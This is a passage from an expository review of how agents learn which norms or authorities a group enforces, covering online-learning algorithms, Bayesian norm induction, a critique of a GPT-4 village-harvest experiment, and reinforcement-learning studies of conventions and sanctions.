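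Increasing the number of predictors from 3 to 96 raises the limit on mistakes by only 12, so a newcomer who is unsure which rival to include can include many. But yesterday's harvest predicts poorly in a village that follows a chief who changes the crop daily, so it can't replace the chiefs altogether.

### Learning only from one's own scoldings

The algorithm assumes that the newcomer finds out the right answer in every round, which is a strong assumption in an obedient village. The established villagers never pick the wrong crop, so newcomers can observe only the scoldings they receive themselves. A newcomer who doesn't pick apples doesn't learn whether picking them would have led to a scolding.

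Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this kind of feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Their learner accepts or rejects each item but finds out whether it was right only if it accepts, much as someone sorting apples has to bite into one to know if it is bad. A learner that wrongly rejects an item gets no correction, so it can keep rejecting similar items forever.

Suppose the newcomer passes one tree each morning and must decide whether to pick its fruit. The cautious policy is to pick only what every chief approves. A newcomer who follows it is never scolded, provided that the village follows one of the chiefs, but learns nothing. The bold policy is to pick whenever at least one chief not yet ruled out approves, and to rule out every chief who approved if a scolding follows. Each scolding rules out at least one chief and never the authoritative one, so a newcomer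 among *n* chiefs is scolded at most *n* − 1 times. That is two scoldings with three chiefs, but it could be 99 with a hundred. A newcomer who saw the right answer every day could use the Halving Algorithm and make at most six mistakes among a hundred chiefs.

With many candidates, it is better to explore less often, though mistakes then keep accumulating. In 2025, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gave the first widely applicable method that makes no random choices. Its mistakes grow at most in proportion to √(*LT* log *T*), where *T* is the number of rounds and *L*, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes the best non-random learner would make in the worst case with full feedback. For some problems that growth is unavoidable. The result assumes that one candidate rule is always right. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) had shown that the Littlestone dimension determines how hard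 the problem is even without that assumption.

A newcomer in the village has more evidence than this, because they can see what the others harvest even when nobody criticizes them for it. Using that evidence means learning from compliance as well as criticism.

### When the village changes its chief

Suppose the village follows Chief A for twenty days and then switches to Chief B, and the two chiefs disagree every day. If the newcomer halves the wrong chief's weight each day, Chief B's weight is about one-millionth of Chief A's by day 20. After the switch, Chief A starts to lose weight, but the newcomer keeps obeying him for another twenty days, until the two weights are level. The bound does not rule this out, because it is relative to the best *single* chief over the whole period, and each chief was wrong half the time.

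Littlestone and Warmuth fix this by no longer reducing a weight once it is small. They leave a weight unchanged if it is at or below *γ*/*n* times the total weight, where *γ* is a number below 1/2. With two chiefs and *γ* = 0.1, Chief B's weight stops falling at 1/32. The newcomer then makes five mistakes, instead of twenty, before the chiefs' weights are equal.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, took a different approach, now known as *fixed share*. After each update, every source gives up a small fraction *α* of its weight, and the learner divides the proceeds equally among all sources. In the notation of Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, if *v*ᵢ is chief *i*'s share of the total weight after the usual penalty, the share for the next round is

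(1 − *α*)*v*ᵢ + *α*/*n*.

With *α* = 0.1, Chief B's share settles at just under a tenth during Chief A's reign, however long it lasts. When the village switches, the newcomer makes three mistakes and then follows Chief B. But the newcomer never becomes fully confident in any chief. If there are many chiefs, the weight they keep receiving can tip a close vote the wrong way.

Herbster and Warmuth bound how much more loss the learner incurs than someone who knew in advance when each change would happen and whom to follow afterwards. For *k* changes over *ℓ* rounds, this additional loss is at most proportional to *k* log *n* + *k* log(*ℓ*/*k*). The first term comes from having to work out who the new authority is, and the second comes from not knowing when the change will happen.

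Some villages might alternate between a summer chief and a winter chief. Fixed share would search all hundred candidates again each time the chief changes. Bousquet and Warmuth's version also mixes in the weights from earlier rounds, so a chief who was once authoritative gains trust faster than one who never was. Identifying the small group of chiefs who matter adds to the learner's loss once, and after that each change adds roughly log 2 instead of log 100.

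None of this is necessary in a scripted village whose authority never changes. There, allowing for change only slows the newcomer down.

### The Bayesian alternative

The weights so far are scores, so a chief with two-thirds of the weight doesn't necessarily have a two-thirds chance of being the authority. A Bayesian newcomer computes that chance directly by listing the possible explanations, working out how probable each one makes the observed events, and updating their beliefs in proportion.

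This requires an assumption about how often villagers make mistakes. Suppose that if the village follows a certain chief, then 90% of the time the villagers react as his announcement implies. The newcomer also considers the possibility that the village follows no one, in which case villagers criticize apple-pickers at random half the time. If the newcomer starts with equal belief in all four explanations, the three rounds in the earlier table give these results.

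| Explanation | Probability of the three reactions | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The village follows Chief A | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| The village follows Chief B | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 84% |
| The village follows Chief C | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 1% |
| The village follows no one | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 14% |

The evidence favours "the village follows Chief B" over "the village follows no one" by 0.729 to 0.125, or nearly 6 to 1. Each further day that fits Chief B multiplies those odds by 1.8, and each day that doesn't fit divides them by 5.

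Including "no one" on the list also lets the newcomer reject a lone chief. If he calls for apples and the villagers scold apple-pickers all five times, the odds against his authority are 3,125 to 1. The newcomer still doesn't know what to pick, because "the village follows no one" doesn't predict whether villagers will scold banana-pickers.

If villagers slip with probability *s*, Bayesian updating multiplies a chief's weight by *s*/(1 − *s*) for each error, relative to a chief who was right. This is the weighted majority update with *β* = *s*/(1 − *s*). Halving is therefore the Bayesian update for someone who expects villagers to slip a third of the time. With 10% slips, *β* is 1/9. Considering only the three chiefs, the newcomer would then put Chief B at 98% after three rounds, compared with 67% under halving. The plum-lover in the previous section needed to be more than 75% sure before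 obeying a chief, so she would obey Chief B if she expected 10% slips but not if she expected villagers to slip a third of the time.

If the assumed slip rate is wrong, those percentages are wrong too, but Littlestone and Warmuth's bound still applies to a newcomer who votes with the Bayesian weights. At *β* = 1/9, the bound is about 1.2 log₂ *n* + 3.7*m* mistakes. Compared with the bound for halving the weights, it allows fewer mistakes for identifying the chief and more for each time the villagers depart from his announcements.

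### Inferring the rules without a chief

A newcomer can also learn the rules from what people do, without consulting the chiefs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that learn this way. Each agent assumes that everyone else may be complying with one shared set of norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests. It also assumes that the others already know those norms for certain, so it doesn't have to estimate what each neighbour believes. The second assumption is accurate in a group whose norms are fixed.

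The evidence comes from people acting against their own interests. Suppose, for illustration, that a hungry villager would take apples from a neighbour's land 60% of the time without a rule against it and 10% of the time with one. Each time a hungry villager walks past the apples, the odds that the rule exists go up by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each time one takes some, the odds go down by a factor of 6. An agent that starts out 5% sure the rule exists would need to see eight hungry villagers in a row walk past before it was 95% sure.

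Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent obtains such probabilities by planning. For each candidate norm, it calculates how valuable each action would be to a neighbour who accepted that norm, and assumes that the neighbour picks more valuable actions more often. The candidates are prohibitions, such as not entering a square that holds someone else's apples, and obligations, which have a trigger, a required result and a deadline. There were 68 candidates, each starting at a probability of 5%. The agent updates each probability separately, as though that candidate were the only norm, because any combination could be in force and an exact calculation would have to compare 2⁶⁸ sets of norms.

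The researchers tested this in a world adapted from Melting Pot. Agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". In the main experiment, one learner spent 300 steps among three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. The learner obeyed any norm it considered at least 95% likely. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

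The learner acquired most of the five norms within the 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that reinforcement learners need when they have no model of the world. The comparison somewhat favors their agent, which began with a working model of its environment and a list that already contained the correct norms. The learner's average confidence in the farmers' obligation to pay cleaners ended at only 0.4. Farmers had to chase a cleaner to pay one and often failed, which the learner took as evidence against the obligation.

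It also learned many norms that nobody held. *Recall* is the share of the real norms that the learner found, and *precision* is the share of the norms it adopted that were real.

| Share of the 300 steps elapsed | Recall, five norms in force | Precision, five norms in force |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

So as the learner observed more, it learned more of the real norms, but a larger share of the norms it adopted were false. Judging by the final averages, it ended up with about thirteen norms, about nine of them false. When only one real norm was in force, final precision was 0.06, which again works out to about nine false norms.

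Some of these errors are harmless. An agent that believes it must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty may also adopt the same rule for 40%, which adds nothing. Updating each candidate separately makes this likely, because both rules get full credit for the same act of cleaning. Other errors could do damage. The learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the other agents kept the river clean enough that it never reached that level. An agent with this belief would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

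Further experiments replaced the fixed group with learners. In one, six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice with almost no belief in any norm replaced each agent that died. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. The prohibition on overharvesting apples persisted even when each agent lived only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived 600 steps, probably in part because a novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also chose again every 10 steps which norms to follow, and often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

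In another experiment, three learners started with no established norms, so the assumption that everyone else already knows the norms was false. They tried out possible norms, treated one another's trials as evidence, and came to agree on a set of norms. Many of these were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless norms largely to their agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believe in.

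That reluctance was necessary because nobody in these experiments punished anyone. The researchers distinguish learning what the norms are from having a reason to obey them, and they studied only the learning. Their method therefore can't tell an enforced norm from a burdensome custom that people keep up voluntarily, a distinction that matters to a newcomer who wants to avoid scoldings. The researchers note that sanctions could be added and would provide both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues instead had their agents learn from public sanctions.

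Rule inference works in a village without any chief, where scoring chiefs is useless. It works poorly in a village whose chief changes the crop every day, because "pick apples" looks right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and no fixed rule about fruit becomes convincing. The rule that stays the same is "pick whatever Chief B announces". The 68 candidates did not include this rule because the world they applied to had no chiefs. An agent that considered one such rule for each chief, alongside ordinary rules about crops, could learn whom the village obeys, or that it obeys nobody.

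## The orchard simulation: a language-model newcomer among scripted villagers

In May 2024, Sarkar and colleagues used a simulated village, Normative Orchards, to test whether a newcomer can learn which chief a group obeys. They put a language-model agent in the village and recorded whether it harvested the crop that the villagers enforced. The agent ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, so the results are an early test of the design and a poor guide to what current models can do.

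### Life in Skymeadow

The village, Skymeadow, has up to five crops: apples, bananas, peaches, oranges and plums. In the sample dialogue, each time step lasts half an hour. One or more Chieftains open the step by announcing which crop everyone should pick. The newcomer and the villagers each make one remark, and then everyone harvests.

The villagers follow hard-coded policies. Their criticism is purely verbal and carries no loss of fruit or money. In one sample rebuke to a villager named Darcy, the speaker is "extremely disappointed in your continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance". A language model can tell directly from such a sentence which chief the speaker cares about. If the villagers often speak this way, the newcomer has much less to infer than the learners in the previous section, who knew only whether criticism had occurred.

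The newcomer starts with a name, a short profile, a description of the community and the goal of maximising rewards. On arrival, its only prompt is to "be a good citizen". That phrase leaves open whether a good citizen obeys the chief or goes along with the neighbours, the choice the experiments set up. The agents are also told that the village does better if everyone harvests the same crop. Sarkar and colleagues suggest this could be because rotating crops raises total production, or because specialising gets the village a better price from other communities.

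### One step with the normative module

The researchers compared two versions of the newcomer. Both use GPT-4 to propose actions and to talk. The baseline has no other guidance, while the other version has a normative module that assesses whether a proposed action is likely to be criticized.

As an example, take a village that obeys Chief B. Chief A has called for bananas and Chief B for apples, and the newcomer starts the step with a weight of 1 on each chief. One step then goes like this:

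1. **Observation.** The newcomer reads the announcements, along with a record of past harvests and criticism.
2. **Candidate action.** GPT-4 proposes an action, such as harvesting bananas.
3. **Community query.** The module asks whether the community will criticise that action. The newcomer was scolded for bananas in the last step, so GPT-4 answers yes.
4. **Institution query.** The module asks whether each chief would criticise it. The answer is no for Chief A and yes for Chief B.
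5. **Weight update.** Chief A's answer differs from the community's, so his weight falls, say to 0.5. Chief B keeps a weight of 1.
6. **Choice.** The weight against bananas is now 1 and the weight against apples is 0.5, so the newcomer harvests apples.

The halving and the comparison in the last step are illustrative, because the paper names the weighted majority algorithm but doesn't specify the size of the penalty or a formula for turning weights into a choice.

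The paper also leaves some doubt about what the weights measure. Sarkar and colleagues write that the agent learns them from the responses to the queries. Taken literally, this means the algorithm treats GPT-4's own forecast of criticism as the correct answer. The forecast can draw on scoldings the agent has seen, but if GPT-4 still misjudges the villagers, the weights will move towards the wrong chief. The algorithm's limit on mistakes will then not apply to the villagers' real reactions.

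If GPT-4 predicts the villagers' reactions well, on the other hand, the newcomer hardly needs the chiefs, because it can pick a crop for which it forecasts no criticism. The weights become useful when the chief calls for a crop that has never come up before. The newcomer has no past scoldings about that crop to learn from, but if it knows whom the villagers obey, it can still predict what they will enforce. The researchers give a similar reason for introducing institutions. Sanctions in real life may not be public, they point out, so a newcomer may see too few of them to learn the rules case by case.

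### A chief whom nobody obeys

In the first experiment, a single chief calls for apples. The villagers all harvest one other crop and criticise anyone who follows the chief. Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of villagers and the number of crops on offer, and measured how often the newcomer picked apples. A newcomer that rarely picks apples has learned to disregard the chief.

The newcomer with the module still picked apples by mistake when there was only one villager, and did so more often when there were more crops to choose from. With five villagers, it almost never made this mistake. The baseline newcomer kept picking a high proportion of apples even though nobody else picked them and the villagers criticised it.

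When there is only one villager, the researchers call the apple-picking erroneous in the main text but reasonable in the results caption, where they reason that the whole community then consists of the newcomer, the chief and one other person. The main text is right, because the chief in this simulation doesn't punish anyone. The lone villager is the only source of criticism and criticises apple-picking, so a newcomer trying to avoid sanctions has no reason to count the chief as half of the community.

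The fall from one villager to five could have several causes. Five villagers produce more criticism in each step, which gives the newcomer more evidence. They also outnumber the chief by more, which is how the caption explains the trend, saying that the newcomer follows "the community consensus". An agent that sided with the majority would behave the same way as one that tracked how well the chief's announcements predicted scoldings. The algorithm can't explain the result, because a lone chief has no rival to outvote him. The module must have rejected him through the community query or something else in GPT-4's reasoning.

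The effect of the number of crops is harder to explain. A newcomer who chose at random would pick apples half the time with two crops and a fifth of the time with five, so its score would improve as crops were added, but the module's score got worse. This may be because a scolding for apples leaves only bananas when there are two crops, but leaves four candidates when there are five. That explanation may be incomplete, since the newcomer could also have looked at what the villager was picking.

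The measure is also more lenient than it looks. A newcomer that picks plums every day while the villagers pick bananas gets a perfect score, because it never picks apples. The experiment therefore tests whether the newcomer can disregard a chief, which is easier than finding out what the villagers want.

### Several chiefs, one authority

The second experiment has several chiefs, and all the villagers obey the same one. This time Sarkar and colleagues varied the numbers of chiefs and villagers. The authoritative chief calls for apples, and the villagers pick apples and criticise anyone who doesn't. A high share of apples is therefore the correct result.

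The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every condition. The baseline often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to punish other choices.

| | One chief, whom the villagers ignore | Several chiefs, one of them authoritative |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct behaviour** | Avoid apples | Pick apples |
| **With the module** | Some apples with one villager, almost none with five | At least 90% apples in every condition |
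| **Baseline** | A high proportion of apples | Often fails to settle on apples |

The baseline picked apples too often when the only chief called for them and not often enough when several chiefs were speaking. It may have been obeying chiefs without checking whether anyone else did. That would explain both results if the other chiefs called for other crops, but the paper doesn't list their announcements. A general bias toward apples wouldn't explain both, because it would have produced good scores in the second experiment.

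GPT-4's weakness here fits earlier work that Sarkar and colleagues cite. One study found that language models generally did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but less well in games that require coordination. Another found that they struggled to refine their beliefs from patterns they observed. The module's questions prompt the model to refine its beliefs in this way, so they could help even if the weights contribute nothing.

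The researchers scored each newcomer after its behaviour had settled, which took between four and eight time steps. They also claim that the module identifies the authority faster, but these scores can't show that, and the paper doesn't report separate settling times for the two versions. A graph of the newcomer's harvests from the first step onward would have shown whether the claim was right.

Each condition had only three runs. A newcomer that ended up on the wrong crop in half of all runs would still get through three without a failure one time in eight, so a good result in a single condition is weak evidence. The overall result of the second experiment is stronger, because the module scored at least 90% however many chiefs and villagers there were. The exact shape of the trends across conditions is less certain.

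### Copying the neighbours would have been enough

A newcomer could have passed both experiments without learning anything about chiefs. In each experiment the villagers all pick the same crop (something other than apples in the first, apples in the second), so a newcomer who copies them chooses correctly from the second step onward. The newcomer also has a reason to copy, because it knows from the instructions that the village does better when everyone harvests the same crop.

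A newcomer could also succeed by trial and error. If it never repeated a harvest that drew criticism, it would give up apples after one scolding in the first experiment, and in the second, which had five crops, it would reach apples after at most four. It would then score perfectly, because the researchers began scoring only after four to eight steps.

The table compares these two strategies with obeying the best-predicting chief. The last column adds a test that Sarkar and colleagues did not run, in which several chiefs each change their announcement every morning.

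| How the newcomer chooses | One ignored chief | Several chiefs, apples every day | Several chiefs, new crops every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies what most villagers picked last time | Avoids apples | Picks apples | Wrong every day |
| Never repeats a harvest that drew criticism | Avoids apples | Finds apples | Soon has no crops left |
| Obeys the chief who best predicts criticism | Picks apples, unless it has another predictor | Picks apples | Right, once it has identified the chief |

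In the two published experiments, copying does better than the strategy the module is meant to implement, but the paper reports no newcomer that only imitates. A few lines of code would have been enough for one that repeated the most common harvest from the previous step. Its results would have shown how much of the module's score an agent could get while ignoring the chiefs.

The study also lacks a comparison with a newcomer that answers the community query but keeps no weights. The module adds several things to the baseline at once, and one of them, a prompt to consider what the neighbours will criticise, might account for the whole improvement. The researchers could also have published the final weights. If the authoritative chief regularly ended with the highest weight, readers would have some direct evidence that the newcomer had identified him, even if it chose its crop on some other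 basis.

None of this proves that the newcomer was copying. A pure copier in the first experiment would have matched even a lone villager, regardless of how many crops were on offer. The newcomer with the module sometimes sided with the chief instead. It may have been weighing the chief's word against the number of people who ignored him, which is neither pure imitation nor the inference the paper describes.

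Later research gives reason to take the objection seriously. Wynn and colleagues found in 2026 that newer language models often copied the harmless quirks of established members along with the enforced norm. In a smaller check, Li and colleagues gave all the established members a habit that nobody enforced, and the model they tested never mistook it for the norm. These results concern different tasks and much newer models, so they can't settle what GPT-4 was doing in the orchard, but they show that researchers need to test for imitation separately.

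### A dilemma without payoffs

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the module leads to "enhanced overall group welfare", but their results are shares of harvests, and they didn't measure welfare. The simulation assigns no value to a basket of apples or plums, and the benefit of everyone picking the same crop is only stated in the instructions.

Without payoffs, there is also no cooperation dilemma, because nobody in Skymeadow earns more from one crop than from another. In the formula *u*′ = *u* − *v*, the payoff *u* is the same for every crop, so any loss *v* from criticism, however small, makes a crop the worse choice. Once the newcomer knows what the villagers want, it has no reason to do anything else.

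Payoffs would be easy to add to the simulation. As in the earlier five-villager example, the newcomer might gain 1 by picking plums and lose 0.5 for each criticism. Plums would then be the better choice if one villager would criticise it, and apples if three or more would. An agent that understands the village correctly should therefore switch from plums to apples as the village grows. The researchers could also compare everyone's total earnings with and without the module, provided they assigned a value to a uniform harvest.

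The experiments also leave half of the module's purpose untested. Sarkar and colleagues say that recognising the authority lets agents coordinate their sanctions, but they scored only the newcomer's harvests, even though it can also criticise others. A newcomer that picked apples every day and criticised its neighbours for doing the same would therefore have received a perfect score.

The researchers concede part of this in their limitations section, where they write that they did not look closely at payoffs, the incentives behind enforcement and compliance, or the range of possible sanctions.

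### The transcript in the appendix

The appendix prints the dialogue from eight steps of a run, covering 8:00 to 11:30 a.m. Alice is the newcomer, and John, Anthony and Jane are the villagers. Chieftain Ophilia, the only chief, calls for apples in every step, but Alice, John and Jane pick bananas each time. The caption reads "Following the correct Authoritative Institution".

That caption can't be right if the institution is Ophilia. Villagers who treated her as authoritative would be picking apples and scolding Alice, but these villagers complain about people who follow Ophilia's orders. The transcript most likely comes from the first experiment and has the wrong caption.

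"The elders" are another candidate for the authority. Everyone in the dialogue appeals to their wisdom, and they supposedly taught the village to diversify its harvest. But the elders never announce anything in the transcript, and four people all pick bananas rather than diversifying. Diversifying would also contradict the instruction that the village does better with a single crop.

The transcript doesn't show Alice learning. She picks bananas at 8:00, before anyone in the transcript has harvested anything or criticized her. In her first remark she complains that many villagers are rushing to harvest apples, though nobody picks any until 10:30. Either the excerpt begins partway through a run, or GPT-4 invented the problem. If this run offered only two crops, bananas would have been her only alternative to apples, which would explain why she made the same choice as the villagers so early.

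The villagers also behave less like scripted agents than the description suggests. Anthony picks apples at 10:30 and again at 11:00, the second time just after warning the others not to neglect bananas. Nobody mentions it, and John and Jane repeat, almost word for word, a general complaint they have been making since 9:00. Over the eight steps, the three villagers harvest bananas 22 times and apples twice. The designers may have added the exceptions on purpose, but the paper doesn't describe any such noise.

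The order of speaking raises a further doubt, because Alice speaks first in every step and the others often agree with her. At 8:00, John agrees with Alice and then repeats her point about the elders. If the villagers' remarks depend on hers, some of the evidence she receives about the village's norm just reflects her own opinion, which scripting the villagers is supposed to prevent. This would matter less if the villagers' harvests and criticism were fixed and only the wording of their remarks varied, but a reader cannot check this because the transcript contains no criticism aimed at a named person.

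### Changing the announcement before anyone acts

A fairly simple remedy for the objection about copying is to have the chiefs change their announcements each morning and the newcomer harvest before any villager does. Suppose the authoritative chief calls for apples on Monday and peaches on Tuesday, while his rival calls for plums and then bananas. A newcomer that copies Monday's harvest brings apples on Tuesday and gets scolded, while one that has worked out which chief the village obeys picks peaches, though it has never seen anyone harvest them.

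In the published dialogue, the villagers talk before they harvest, so a newcomer could learn the day's crop from the conversation and copy the villagers. The researchers would have to move the discussion to after the harvest or make the newcomer commit to a crop before hearing the discussion.

A smaller change to the second experiment would work nearly as well. The chiefs could keep to their usual announcements until the newcomer's behaviour had settled, then swap them in the next step. If the authoritative chief goes from apples to plums and his rival from plums to apples, the copier stays with apples and the newcomer who trusts the right chief switches to plums. Three runs would be too few, because a newcomer who tossed a coin between the two chiefs would pass all three one time in eight. With ten runs, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

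The authoritative chief should not always speak first or have the same name, in case GPT-4 prefers one position or name. The researchers should also decide whether villagers may mention the chief when they scold someone. If they may, a newcomer can pass the test by reading the chief's name in the scolding. That is a legitimate way to learn who has authority, but it tests reading more than the ability to infer authority from patterns of criticism.

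The first experiment needs its own version because its description is ambiguous. Sarkar and colleagues say that the villagers don't base their behaviour on the chief's announcements, but also that they criticise people who follow his guidance. These statements can both be true while he calls for apples every day, but they conflict once he calls for bananas, which the villagers already pick. If the villagers merely ignore him, they will keep picking bananas, but if they object to obedience itself, they will scold anyone who does so. A newcomer that has learned to disregard the chief would be right in the first case but wrong in the second, where the sensible rule is to do something other than what he says.

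Passing the test with changing announcements would show that the newcomer had linked the villagers' behaviour to a particular chief, but it would not quite establish trust in the sense used here, which concerns predictions about punishment. The newcomer might have noticed only that its neighbours always pick what Chief B announces, and joined in without considering what they would scold. A further test could separate these explanations by having the villagers harvest what Chief B announces but criticise only the people who ignore Chief A. A newcomer that cares about sanctions should then obey Chief A, while one that copies its neighbours' obedience will follow Chief B. This village would have no authoritative institution by the usual definition, because the villagers follow one chief and punish people for ignoring the other, but the newcomer's choice would show which kind of evidence it was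 using.

### What became of the orchard

There appears to be no replication of the orchard experiments and no later version of the paper with new results. Sarkar and colleagues offer their environment as a platform for other researchers but do not say where to find the code. They report spending more than $300 on access to OpenAI's models.

*Altared Environments* studies normative infrastructure with reinforcement learners, so it doesn't test the 2024 module. Wynn and colleagues revived the term "normative module" in 2026 for several new designs. They describe their study as, to their knowledge, the first to evaluate normative competence in language models. This is surprising because the 2024 paper had already called its agent normatively competent, and Hadfield co-wrote both papers. Neither the 2026 paper nor the one by Li and colleagues, which Hadfield also co-wrote, cites the orchard study.

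The newer work lends some support to the orchard's finding of a gap between the baseline and the module in Skymeadow. Wynn and colleagues report that a newcomer with only a memory of past rounds largely failed to follow the group's norm, and that adding an explicit step for working out or imitating the norm helped considerably. But the newcomers in both 2026 studies have no chiefs to choose between, so neither study tests whether a current language model can tell which of several institutions a group obeys.

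## Reinforcement-learning simulations: hidden rules, displayed rules and public sanctions

Sarkar and colleagues kept the orchard's norm fixed by scripting the villagers' behavior. Other researchers, working earlier or at about the same time, let every agent learn and put the norm into the game's scoring instead. The agents aren't told the rule, but they gain points for punishing someone who breaks it and lose points for punishing anyone else.

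These simulations date from 2020 to 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, since newer studies of newcomers rely largely on language models. The agents in the simulations must learn everything from scratch, including that berries are worth eating. But the simulations show how a group starts to enforce a rule, which a scripted village cannot show.

### The berry game

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies a game called Allelopathic Harvest. Twenty-four agents roam a field of 685 berry plants, initially divided evenly among five colours. An agent can eat ripe berries, replant an unripe berry in another colour, or fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 200 steps. Each agent earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Berries ripen faster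 when more plants share their colour, so the field produces the most when all the plants are one colour, a *monoculture*.

Later studies use a smaller version with sixteen agents and three colours. Half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and nobody prefers blue. The table gives approximate payoffs for this version if a berry's chance of ripening is proportional to its colour's share of the field and agents eat whatever ripens. A colour with a third of the plants then yields a ninth of what a full field would, because there are a third as many plants and each ripens a third as fast. Payoffs are in points per berry that a monoculture would have produced.

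| Field | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 2 | 1 |
| All green | 1 | 2 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 |
| Half red, half green | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A third of each colour | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Every agent does better in any monoculture, even a blue one, than in a field split between red and green. But the two halves of the group disagree about which colour to choose, and an agent who plants the losing colour has wasted the effort. Köster, McKee and colleagues call this the start-up problem. It is the equilibrium selection problem of the two-crop village, made harder because the agents have to discover the payoffs.

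The other difficulty is free-riding. Planting itself earns no reward and takes time that an agent could spend eating, while the whole group benefits from the faster ripening. Each agent therefore has an incentive to leave the planting to others.

Free-riding limited the harvest even when all 24 agents preferred the same colour. Planting stopped being worthwhile once that colour covered about 58% of the field. When four equal groups preferred different colours, the agents replanted over one another's work, fired at one another more and ate less. Keeping a convention was much easier than establishing one. When the field started as a yellow monoculture, groups with different tastes learned to leave it alone, and nobody planted or fired.

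Agents sometimes stopped planting the colour they preferred. In a longer run, the largest group, with eleven members, preferred red, and the other three groups had five, four and four members. Each group began by planting its favourite colour. The blue group and later the yellow group then switched to red, which spread over the field.

The beam made coordination worse, and the agents settled more fully on one colour when the researchers disabled it. This fits the earlier example of the five villagers, where criticism of both crops deterred nobody. An agent could fire at anyone for any reason, including to keep a rival away from nearby berries, so being hit was weak evidence of what the group wanted planted.

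These agents also didn't adjust to each new group of players. In one experiment, Köster, McKee and colleagues trained twelve neural networks and drew the 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the most popular colour varied between episodes. The agents could have learned to identify the colour with the most support in each episode and adopt it, but instead they learned a convention over many episodes and carried it into the next. They never acquired the ability that a newcomer needs to work out a community's norms soon after arriving.

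### Paying agents to punish the right neighbour

If a beam that agents can fire for any reason doesn't help, the designer can try rewarding them for firing it at rule-breakers. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents forage in a world where one kind of berry is poisonous, but the harm comes later. By then, an agent has eaten many other berries and can't easily tell which one was responsible, which researchers call a credit-assignment problem.

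The study compares a world with no rule, a world where eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and a world where eating a harmless berry is also taboo. Under a taboo, agents receive a reward for punishing an offender. *Altared Environments*, a later study that borrows the design, calls the rule a hidden classification institution, because it sorts behaviour into punishable and acceptable but no agent can see it. Agents can detect the rule only through the points they gain or lose when they punish.

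The taboo on poison helped the agents avoid it, because punishment comes sooner after the offence than sickness does. Surprisingly, adding the taboo on the harmless berry improved the group's overall returns further. The researchers call this kind of taboo a "silly rule" because breaking it does no direct harm to anyone.

The researchers attribute the improvement to practice. In DeepMind's summary of the study, they explain that agents have to learn both to enforce rules and to comply with them, and that a silly rule gives them more chances to learn enforcement. Suppose agents eat poison twice an episode and the harmless taboo berry eight times. With both taboos, the group has ten offences to practise on instead of two. Catching an offender takes much the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so practice on harmless offences makes punishment for eating poison more reliable, which gives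 the other agents a clear reason to avoid it.

The extra rule makes agents give up edible berries and spend time punishing one another for eating them. In Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, the benefit of practice in punishing outweighed these losses, but it may not elsewhere. Agents that already know how to punish gain nothing from more practice. A language model's training text already includes many examples of people scolding one another, so the finding gives little reason to expect that silly rules would help it in the same way.

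The reward also gives agents a motive to punish, which the theory of the sanction game lacked, but it doesn't explain why they would enforce a rule without being rewarded.

### Harmless rules as evidence that people enforce anything

Silly rules can also help agents that have already learned how to punish. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that people watch how others react to harmless offences to judge whether they would react to harmful ones. The paper models belief rather than reinforcement learning.

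They take an example from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers and use only dark ones. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned only what makes an arrow fly would drop most of these practices. But the practices are rules. When one man broke them by making unusually long arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him, and he did not socialise with the rest of the village.

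In the model, some of a group's 100 members are *punishers*, who always punish violations they witness. Members know the rules but not how many punishers there are. In each interaction, the computer picks two members at random and makes one the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider then obeys a rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Either way, members see whether the bystander was a punisher. A member can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero.

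If we ignore costs, staying is worthwhile when more than half the members are punishers. Suppose a member believes that 60% are, but holds this belief weakly because something has recently disrupted the group. The researchers represent her belief by two counts, 1.2 for punishers and 0.8 for non-punishers, and add 1 to the appropriate count after each observation. If the next bystander doesn't punish, her estimate falls from 0.6 to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and staying no longer looks worthwhile. For a member with long experience, whose counts are 30 and 20, the same observation would lower the estimate only to 30/51, or about 0.59.

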